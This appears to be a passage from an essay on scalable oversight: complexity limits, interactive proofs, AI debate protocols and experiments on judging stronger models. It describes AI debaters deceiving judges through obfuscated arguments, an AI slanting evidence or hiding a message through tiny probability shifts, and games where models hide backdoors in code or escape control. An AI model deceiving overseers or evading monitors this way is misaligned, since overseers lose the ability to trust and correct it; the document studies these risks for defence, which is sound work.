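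AI has made a similar advance on the question of how many colours it takes to paint a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. OpenAI later announced that five are not enough either. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch explains that OpenAI's proof used a quite different approach, although he at first assumed that it had searched for a larger network.

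Another AI proof ruled out "Landau–Siegel zeros" in number theory, which mathematicians had been trying to do for decades. The proof was only eight pages long, and mathematicians soon cut it to five, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

These cases are a good reason not to assume that a theorem with a long proof has no shorter one. But they are poor evidence of how often short proofs exist, since nobody can list the theorems that lack them. Heule and colleagues suggest that, in their own problem, there may be a point for every number of colours beyond which no colouring works, but that the proofs may grow so quickly with the number of colours that standard mathematics can't prove the general rule.

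### An AI has the same limits

A much more intelligent AI would still be a computer. Aaronson proposes as a principle that no physical device, including a quantum computer, can solve the hardest problems in NP quickly. On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm reduces a general search from 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿᐟ², which is still exponential. Extra speed doesn't help much either. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can solve it in the same time only for values of n up to about 20 larger.

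Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, conclude that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of these problems. They think its advantage over people probably comes from facts it has learned about the world. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It seems to solve a problem that is very hard in general, but it has probably learned what natural proteins tend to have in common.

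This is partly encouraging for overseers. If an AI's conclusion depends on a fact that people haven't noticed, the AI may be able to point it out, and people may be able to test it. But what a system has learned may be spread across billions of numbers, with no short summary.

The limits on AI also don't stop it from getting far ahead of people. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years without P equalling NP. A computer that performs a billion steps a second performs about 86 trillion in a day. If every step mattered to its conclusion, a person checking one a second would need 2.7 million years. There may be ways to check such a long argument without reading all of it, but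 nobody could follow it step by step.

### Is "understandable given unlimited time" worth claiming?

Aaronson's essay gives a good reason to be suspicious of claims about what is possible in principle. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always do this by trying every possible proof, but if it has to try 2ⁿ of them and n is 1,000, the stars will have burned out long before it finishes. Gödel wanted to know whether there is a much faster method, and this became the P versus NP question.

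Aaronson argues that the difference between polynomial and exponential time often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite. One of his examples is about what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually. Yet nobody would say that we already know that number, because we know of no fast way to work it out. Saying that people could understand something given unlimited time is a bit like saying that we know this larger prime.

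Deutsch's claim still has content, because McGinn would reject it even if people had unlimited time. Aaronson himself says complexity theory tends not to help when the question is only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of reasoning between them.

But the claim has little content when the obstacle is length. Anyone with unlimited time and notebooks could go through every step of any finite argument, though they might not grasp why its conclusion was true. Deutsch could consistently say that the Pythagorean triples proof is not an explanation, so his claim doesn't cover it. Overseers would still have to deal with truths that have proofs but no explanations.

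For overseers, it is more useful to ask how quickly the work of understanding a system grows with its size. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to understand the part of a power grid's software that controls each station, and the parts don't affect one another. Then 200 stations would take 2,000 hours, which four engineers could manage in three months. Now suppose that every combination of working and failed stations needs its own check. Just 40 stations would have about a trillion combinations, and checking one per second would take about 34,800 years. People could understand either system given unlimited time, but only the first before the deadline for approving it.

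## How can a weak checker test the claims of a much stronger reasoner?

People who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check it by asking the right questions. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". A powerful computer, the prover, makes a claim, and a much weaker one, the verifier, questions it before accepting or rejecting the claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, but a dishonest one, however powerful, must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. The verifier's main advantage is picking its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

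### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol is a simple example. Take the formula g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 3. The prover claims that its values add up to 17 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values, 3, 3, 5 and 6, are easy to add by hand, but a formula with 30 variables would have more than a billion. The protocol lets the verifier test the total while evaluating g only once. Both sides do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

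1. The prover adds up g over the two values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 6. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it in for x. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 5 × 10 + 6 = 56.
3. The prover sends 10y + 23 as its formula for g(10, y). The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 23 + 33 = 56, as it should.
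4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 10 × 7 + 23 = 93. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 + 3 = 93 for itself and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 18. The true formula, 5x + 6, gives 17, so the prover must send a false one, such as 6x + 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula can agree with the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. If the verifier picks 10, the false formula gives 66 instead of 56, and the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. The prover could get lucky in either of the two rounds, so the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. With a prime number near a trillion in place of 101, this limit would be about two in a trillion.

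The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier exist for every problem in PSPACE and for no others. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

This includes many claims with no known short proof. In the Pythagorean triples problem, for instance, the claim is that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives some triple a single colour. Write 0 for red and 1 for blue, and let a, b and c be the colours of the numbers in a triple. Then a + b + c − ab − bc − ca is 0 if all three colours are the same and 1 otherwise. Multiplying these expressions for all the triples gives 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other. Adding up the products over all colourings therefore counts the valid ones,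 and the claim is that this total is 0. With a suitable modulus, a verifier could test the claim in 7,825 rounds instead of reading a 200-terabyte proof.

However, the prover would have to compute sums with up to 2⁷⁸²⁴ terms, which is probably far harder than the search that produced the original proof. The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI has.

### When human judgement is part of the calculation

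In the last step of the example, the verifier worked out g(10, 7), although the claim was only about the values 0 and 1. It could do this because g is a formula. Suppose g instead recorded whether an engineer would accept the state of a power grid, where x and y stood for switches that are either open or closed. The engineer could judge all four combinations, but could not judge a grid with a switch in position 10, because the switch has no such position.

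Computer scientists model this kind of judgement as an "oracle", a source that answers questions without anyone seeing how it works. An oracle can also stand for a laboratory test or the web. A result "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone can consult an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativizes. The PCP theorem allows a verifier to test a specially encoded solution by reading only three random bits of it.

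*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a good rule when people are the judges, but it doesn't apply when a program with known rules, such as a proof assistant, can check everything that matters.

No protocol can reduce the verifier's work on all calculations that use an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this and explain that if a conclusion depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, a verifier that skips some of them may miss an error. Any efficient protocol therefore needs a further assumption about the calculation, the AI systems or the judge.

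### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the line of argument that the debaters think decides the answer, not everything that could be said about the two places.

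Debate can also break down a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and her two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After at most seven splits, she is making a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 = 7 × 13.

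The engineers could treat the safety argument for their grid software the same way. Alice divides it into ten parts and states what each part establishes, and Bob says which part is wrong. If each round narrows the dispute to a tenth of the remaining steps, seven rounds reduce ten million steps to one, which an engineer then judges.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time and both debaters play perfectly. The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether there is a first move such that, whatever the reply, there is a next move, and so on, until a quick check at the end decides who has won. A debate has the same form. The result relativizes because the final check is about an ordinary case, which a person can judge as well as a formula can.

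Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the comparison between debate and PSPACE as an analogy, and they don't expect any real AI to solve every problem in PSPACE. In practice, debate relies on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments are needed to find out where this is true.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They had found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, their answer to this tactic was cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

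They had no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

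Barnes and Christiano think debate could probably cope with this example, because the argument looks suspicious. The arguments in the physics debates were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater with a false answer makes a series of supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. But neither debater knows which of them are false.

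The judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it contains a mistake somewhere, and another who says it doesn't. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic dishonest. In the grid debate, Bob might know that one of the ten million steps is false but not which one. He would have to guess the right tenth seven times in a row. His chance of doing so is one in ten million, the same as if he picked a single step at random.

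Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust little more than the conclusions the debaters could fully verify themselves. This leaves out a lot of knowledge. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something they couldn't prove in steps a layperson could check. Their argument is short because it relies on concepts they trust from long experience. An AI could likewise know that a design is dangerous without being able to show it.

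### Three ways to help an honest debater

One solution is to make Alice write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, as in doubly efficient debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can't lose track of a flaw because he can check every step himself. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

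The debaters use human judgement at every step, but they predict it from what they have learned about people. Actual people answer questions only during training, and only when the judge needs them to. Once the system is in use, nobody judges the debates, and its users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

This could work for the grid argument, which already exists as ten million separate steps. It doesn't help with conclusions that an AI reached by something like an expert's intuition, because no one may be able to write out the reasoning behind them.

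The fixed number of judgements can also be very large if people don't always give the same answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of the protocol for this case. Even for arguments that are not very sensitive to errors in their steps, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The figure comes from a mathematical proof, not a practical design, and far fewer judgements might be enough.

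A second approach, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice split a claim into parts again. It first appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice earns most of her reward by finding a part where his estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low.

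Suppose that one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point, so she gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can find.

Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

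Alice also has to know the answer to every part when she is telling the truth, and Bob needs more computing power than she has. The bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. If an argument isn't stable, Alice loses on average even if she is right, so the protocol may reject true claims, though it shouldn't reward false ones.

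The 2025 version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun and colleagues in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts, and wins, or picks a part to examine at random, with probabilities that depend on how the parts combine. Suppose Alice concludes that most papers on a subject support her. If she says that two thirds do, when in fact no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must fail to support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a mistake about one paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that it is too sensitive.

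Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob does well on average over many questions, using a strategy that may depend on Alice's. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Bob needs about ρᵈ tries to find a flaw in an argument with d levels. If each claim depends on 99 others, a three-level argument has about 970,000 claims at the bottom, but with ρ = 4 Bob needs only 64 tries, up to a constant factor.

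Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on any such argument, so they call theirs "instance-optimal". Further progress would require knowing something about how people judge.

The grid argument is as unstable as an argument can be, because every step in it has to be right. If Alice splits it into ten parts at each of seven levels, ρ is 10 and Bob needs about ten million tries, so he might as well read the whole argument. That is still practical, because Bob is a computer and the engineers look only at what he finds, but it means these protocols can't save work for both Bob and the engineers.

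### Doing without an honest opponent

All these debates assume that at least one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. This assumption worries Chen and colleagues because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting. Two copies of the same model might also share a blind spot, or cooperate.

Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. They assume that the calculation is "robust", meaning that changing a small fraction of its human judgements would not change the result. The prover uses ordinary interactive proofs to show that its conclusion follows from a list of questions and answers, and the verifier puts a random sample of the questions to real people. If the conclusion is false, more than that small fraction of the answers must be wrong. If the fraction is 1 per cent, 300 random checks would have about a 5 per cent chance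 of missing every wrong answer.

They say people can make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This protects a conclusion from one person's slip, but not from a false step in the argument that the conclusion depends on, as in the grid argument. They also give a protocol for calculations that aren't robust, but it requires the oracle to follow a simple algebraic formula. That may be possible for a database, but it is hard to imagine for human judgement.

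Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this kind of check more efficient by rewinding the AI, which is impossible with a human witness. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The AI can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no record of the first.

Tests of the protocol used calculations with up to 67 million judgements, made by a simple program that recognises handwritten digits instead of by a person. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Random checks can achieve this only if a false result would require roughly 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, so these calculations must have tolerated many wrong answers. The protocol saved the verifier time only on calculations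 with more than about seven million judgements.

Rewinding also requires the verifier to restore every place where the AI can store notes, or the guarantee fails. This is easy for a model on an isolated computer but much harder for an agent that can send email and browse the web.

Sometimes an AI's conclusion rests on confidential data, such as medical records or the structure of a new drug, and the data's owner wants others to check the conclusion without seeing the data. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such a check is impossible in general when it relies on an oracle, with or without debate. For example, a verifier who asks a laboratory whether a secret molecule is toxic has to reveal the molecule's structure.

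They propose getting round this by having whoever answers the AI's questions digitally sign each answer. The AI can then prove that its conclusion follows from genuine answers without showing them, and without needing an honest opponent or a robust calculation. But somebody has to sign every answer the calculation uses. An automated laboratory could do that, but people could not sign ten million judgements in three months.

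The protocols differ mainly in what they assume:

| Protocol | The reasoning | The AI systems | The judge or verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check and other classical interactive proofs | A precise calculation with no human judgement | One prover, which may lie and has unlimited power | Calculates correctly and picks random questions |
| Debate (2018) | Any problem in PSPACE | Two opponents with unlimited power who play perfectly | Is right about the final step |
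| Doubly efficient debate | Has a complete argument in steps people could judge | One honest debater, which can write out or check the whole argument | Is right about the disputed step, at least on average over many judgements |
| Prover-estimator debate | Splits into parts in a stable way | An honest Alice knows the answer to every part; Bob has more computing power than she has | Is right about the final part |
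| Instance-optimal debate | Splits into parts in a stable way | One honest debater; Bob can afford about ρᵈ tries | Is right about the final part and whether each split makes sense |
| Single-prover protocols | Is robust, or uses an oracle with a simple algebraic form | One prover, which may lie; some versions limit its power | Gets correct answers to the sampled questions |
| Rewindable proofs | Is robust | One prover, which may lie but can't keep notes between rewinds | Gets correct answers and can restore the prover's state |

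### When the person checking makes mistakes

Most of these protocols treat human judgements as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that people sometimes carry out a check wrongly. Suppose that a check would pass a false claim with probability at most q if the reviewer did it correctly, and that the reviewer does it correctly with probability at least c. Then the false claim passes with probability at most

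1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

One example from Zhang and colleagues is checking whether somebody has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The reviewer could redo the multiplication or use a quicker test, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. If the reviewer makes a mistake in slightly under 1 per cent of the quick tests, a wrong answer has at most a 3.3 per cent chance of passing five of them. If the reviewer instead redoes the whole multiplication, with a 6.2 per cent chance of a mistake, a wrong answer could get through that often. Zhang and colleagues chose these error rates for illustration, and if the multiplication were somewhat easier, redoing it once would also have met their target of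 5 per cent.

Each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the same example, five quick tests accept a correct answer at least 91 per cent of the time, but ten tests are guaranteed to accept it only about 83 per cent of the time. Finding a single false step in the grid argument would take millions of random checks, and a reviewer who wrongly failed even one sound step in a hundred would almost certainly reject a perfect argument long before finishing them.

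A judge's mistakes can do more damage during training than when it checks a single claim. In November 2026 Lechner and colleagues studied how AI systems learn from debates decided by a fallible judge. They measured the difficulty of a learning problem by d, the number of wrong answers the system gives before it has learned enough, if every verdict is correct. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, then on some problems the system must give a number of wrong answers proportional to d × k, roughly as if each wrong verdict made it start again.

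In ordinary learning, where the system sees the correct answer after each attempt, mistakes from these two sources mostly add up instead of multiplying. If d is 50 and the judge makes 20 mistakes, the total number of mistakes is about 100 for ordinary learning and 1,000 for debate, ignoring constant factors. Debate does worse because the system sees only whether the judge accepted an argument for an answer, not the correct answer itself.

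Lechner and colleagues built special problems to prove this, so typical problems may be less fragile. They also prove that no problem is much worse, since a suitable learning method makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average. However, the positive result is for debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge wants. In one of their examples, the judge never makes a mistake, yet opposed debaters may get half of all answers wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. This is awkward for debate as a safety method, which relies on competition to expose lies.

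Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. People's judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough. Training must have come close to the best strategies for the debate game, those strategies must produce few mistakes, and the error rate must not rise once the system is in use. Finally, a system with that error rate must not be able to cause an unacceptable outcome. A low error rate may be enough for a system that answers many minor questions, but a single mistake about the grid software could cause a blackout.

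### True answers with a slant

Even a debate that reaches the correct verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The AI arguing that it is unsafe also has the goal of making the judge blame neglected maintenance. It can win honestly while choosing evidence that points to poor maintenance as the cause.

They prove a version of this for doubly efficient debate. At each step Alice reports a probability, which she can shift up or down by a small amount Δ to convey information. Bob can't object, because a shift this small looks like ordinary sampling error. After T steps, she has conveyed an amount of information at least proportional to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to convey. In the least sensitive case, their theorem guarantees that shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points have almost no effect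 on the verdict. Over ten million steps, shifts that small could convey most of a hidden message, depending on the constant in the theorem.

Bob can partly remedy this by also checking the average of Alice's errors over many steps. Over 10,000 steps, he can detect a steady shift about a hundred times smaller than he could in a single step, though the verifier has to do more work to confirm it. Alice could still avoid detection by using even smaller shifts.

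The theorem measures only how much information the record of the debate contains, not whether anyone notices or believes it. Some of that information might even be useful, since the bridge's owners would probably want to know about neglected maintenance. But a judge who has learned that an AI's conclusion is correct shouldn't assume that the AI chose its evidence neutrally.

### Claims that are hard to state precisely

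Interactive proofs show that people can sometimes check a conclusion without following the argument for it. The sum-check verifier never examines most of the terms in the sum, and a debate judge may see one step in ten million. A person who relies on such a check still has to understand the claim, what the protocol assumes, and any step they are asked to judge.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their theorems to claims that are definitely true or false. "This timetable has no conflicts" is such a claim if there is a list of what counts as a conflict, but "This software is safe" isn't one until somebody defines "safe".

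Debate can start from a vaguer question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 theorem covers instructions in ordinary language, with the correct answer defined as the one people would reach if they carefully judged every step. This replaces "Is the software safe?" with "Would people conclude that it is safe after a very long and careful review?" The second question is better defined, but people could still be wrong about the software's safety after such a review.

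One advantage of debate over a formal proof is that an opponent can point out what a model leaves out. If Alice's model of the power grid left out trees, Bob could say so, and an engineer would understand the objection at once. But this works only if Bob knows that trees matter and the judge agrees.

The objection might also depend on a concept that the judge doesn't have. Splitting an argument into shorter parts doesn't necessarily make its ideas simpler. If McGinn is right that people can never form some concepts, a debate that depended on one of them would end in a step that no human could judge. Deutsch would expect the judge to learn the concept eventually, but that could take years, and developers who train an AI through debate may need thousands of verdicts a day.

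## How well do people judge arguments from systems that know more than they do?

Debate works only if the judge usually gets the final step right, and no theorem can show that people do. Several research teams have run experiments to test this since 2023. In nearly all of these experiments, the judge reads a whole debate and picks an answer instead of ruling on one disputed step, which is a simpler kind of debate than the theorems describe.

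### One adviser or two

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for early research and then gave up. Claude wrote in support of the false statement, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

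In one group, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude. Before the debate, 38 of them had the right answer, and afterwards 53 did. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In another group, 80 people questioned a single Claude adviser, which might be defending either statement. The number with the right answer fell from 41 to 39, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

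The debates mostly changed judges' minds in the right direction, but the judges still weren't very accurate. Someone guessing at random would get at least 53 out of 92 right about one time in eleven. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, which left it more room to improve. With groups this small, the final difference between debate and the single adviser could easily be due to chance.

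Combining judgements helped more than discussion did. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. Before the debate 33 of the 72 groups were right, and afterwards 47 were. When judges talked to each other after a debate, their accuracy hardly changed.

People using AI are usually in the position of the 80 who had a single adviser. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Real models aren't wrong half the time, so this experiment may make single advisers look worse than they are. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, allowed for this by looking at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judges, which were weaker AI models, found the adviser just as convincing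 when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the first, the judges were a little less accurate when the first was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. This is usually better for oversight, since its main purpose is to catch wrong answers.

### When the judge hasn't seen the evidence

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study lacked background knowledge. Earlier researchers hid a text from the judge, which made the gap between judge and debaters larger and easier to control. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, had the story and could quote from it, and software verified each quotation. People chose correctly 60 per cent of the time on their own, 78 per cent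 with a single adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to get at least 89 per cent right, so debate made up for most of the disadvantage of not having read it.

A few months earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar experiment with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser, although the debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. When a single adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40 per cent of the time. In about half of all the mistakes made with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence.

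When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. Judges scored 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with a single adviser. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Newer models may not have this weakness.

Khan and colleagues tested how more persuasive models affect the accuracy of AI judges. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most convincing. The judges became less accurate when a single adviser argued this way, but more accurate when both sides of a debate did, because the extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This result is encouraging for debate as a method of oversight.

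But a hidden text is an unusual kind of gap in knowledge, because the stories are in plain English and a judge who sees the right passage can understand it at once. A judge who lacks a concept could read the right passage and still not see why it matters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differ from the judges only in access to information, and that future models may also be better than their judges at reasoning. They also warn that their results depend on checked quotations, without which a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

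### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested gaps in both information and ability, using nine sets of questions and AI judges of different strengths. When they hid an article from the judge, debate usually helped, though letting the judge read the article helped more. When they hid nothing and asked about subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than alone, and the weakest judge did worse.

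*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) gives a more hopeful picture of gaps in reasoning. The study used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

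Adding the critic improved the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings. The score combines how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, and most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic could, for example, name an input on which a program would give the wrong output, and the judge could then work through that one case. A debate judge has the same advantage when someone points out that 91 is 7 × 13. A judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight could still recognise many wrong solutions once a critic had shown it where to look.

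In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking for itself. The judge summarised the critic's opinion when it should have tested it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single written criticism helped about as much as a full debate, which would let this kind of oversight use fewer resources.

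Both studies used AI models as judges, and these may not behave as people would. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Developers may need far more verdicts than people can provide, so they will be tempted to replace human judges with models like these.

A critic would probably help the grid engineers if they could test the flaw in the safety argument, such as a combination of power-station failures that the software handles badly. They could run that case on a simulator without understanding the rest of the argument. None of these experiments shows what would happen if the critic's objection relied on an idea the engineers had never encountered.

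### How quickly does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the size of the gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability

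p = 1/(1 + 10ᵈ), where d = (H − G)/400.

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, and one rated 800 points lower wins about one in a hundred.

A model that is cleverer in general isn't necessarily better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore compared each model's rating in the game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is clever enough to play at all, then rise steadily, then level off once it plays as well as anyone could. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

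| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains most from being cleverer in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two stronger models argue | 51.7% | The overseer |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% | The overseer, though both sides gain |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% | The opponent |
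| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | The overseer |

On these estimates, a debate judge facing a 400-point gap does hardly any better than chance. Debate seems to do best by far only because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games.

The estimates already assume that the overseer gets help where it is useful. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Smaller gaps are easier to manage, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall result, but the success rates still fell further as the gap widened beyond 400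 points.

These percentages don't measure how well people would oversee real systems. The players were all AI models, some of them acting out a story, and the hidden changes in the code were often obvious to humans. The decline also doesn't always mean that the overseer failed to understand something. In Backdoor Code, cleverer models won more often because more of their harmful changes worked, but their working changes were no better hidden than those of less clever models.

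We also can't tell from the results whether understanding stops at a hard limit or gradually gets more difficult. The formula gives the weaker side some chance of winning however large the gap between the two sides, so the fitted curves would slope gently downwards even if the overseer understood nothing beyond some point.

### Convincing and correct

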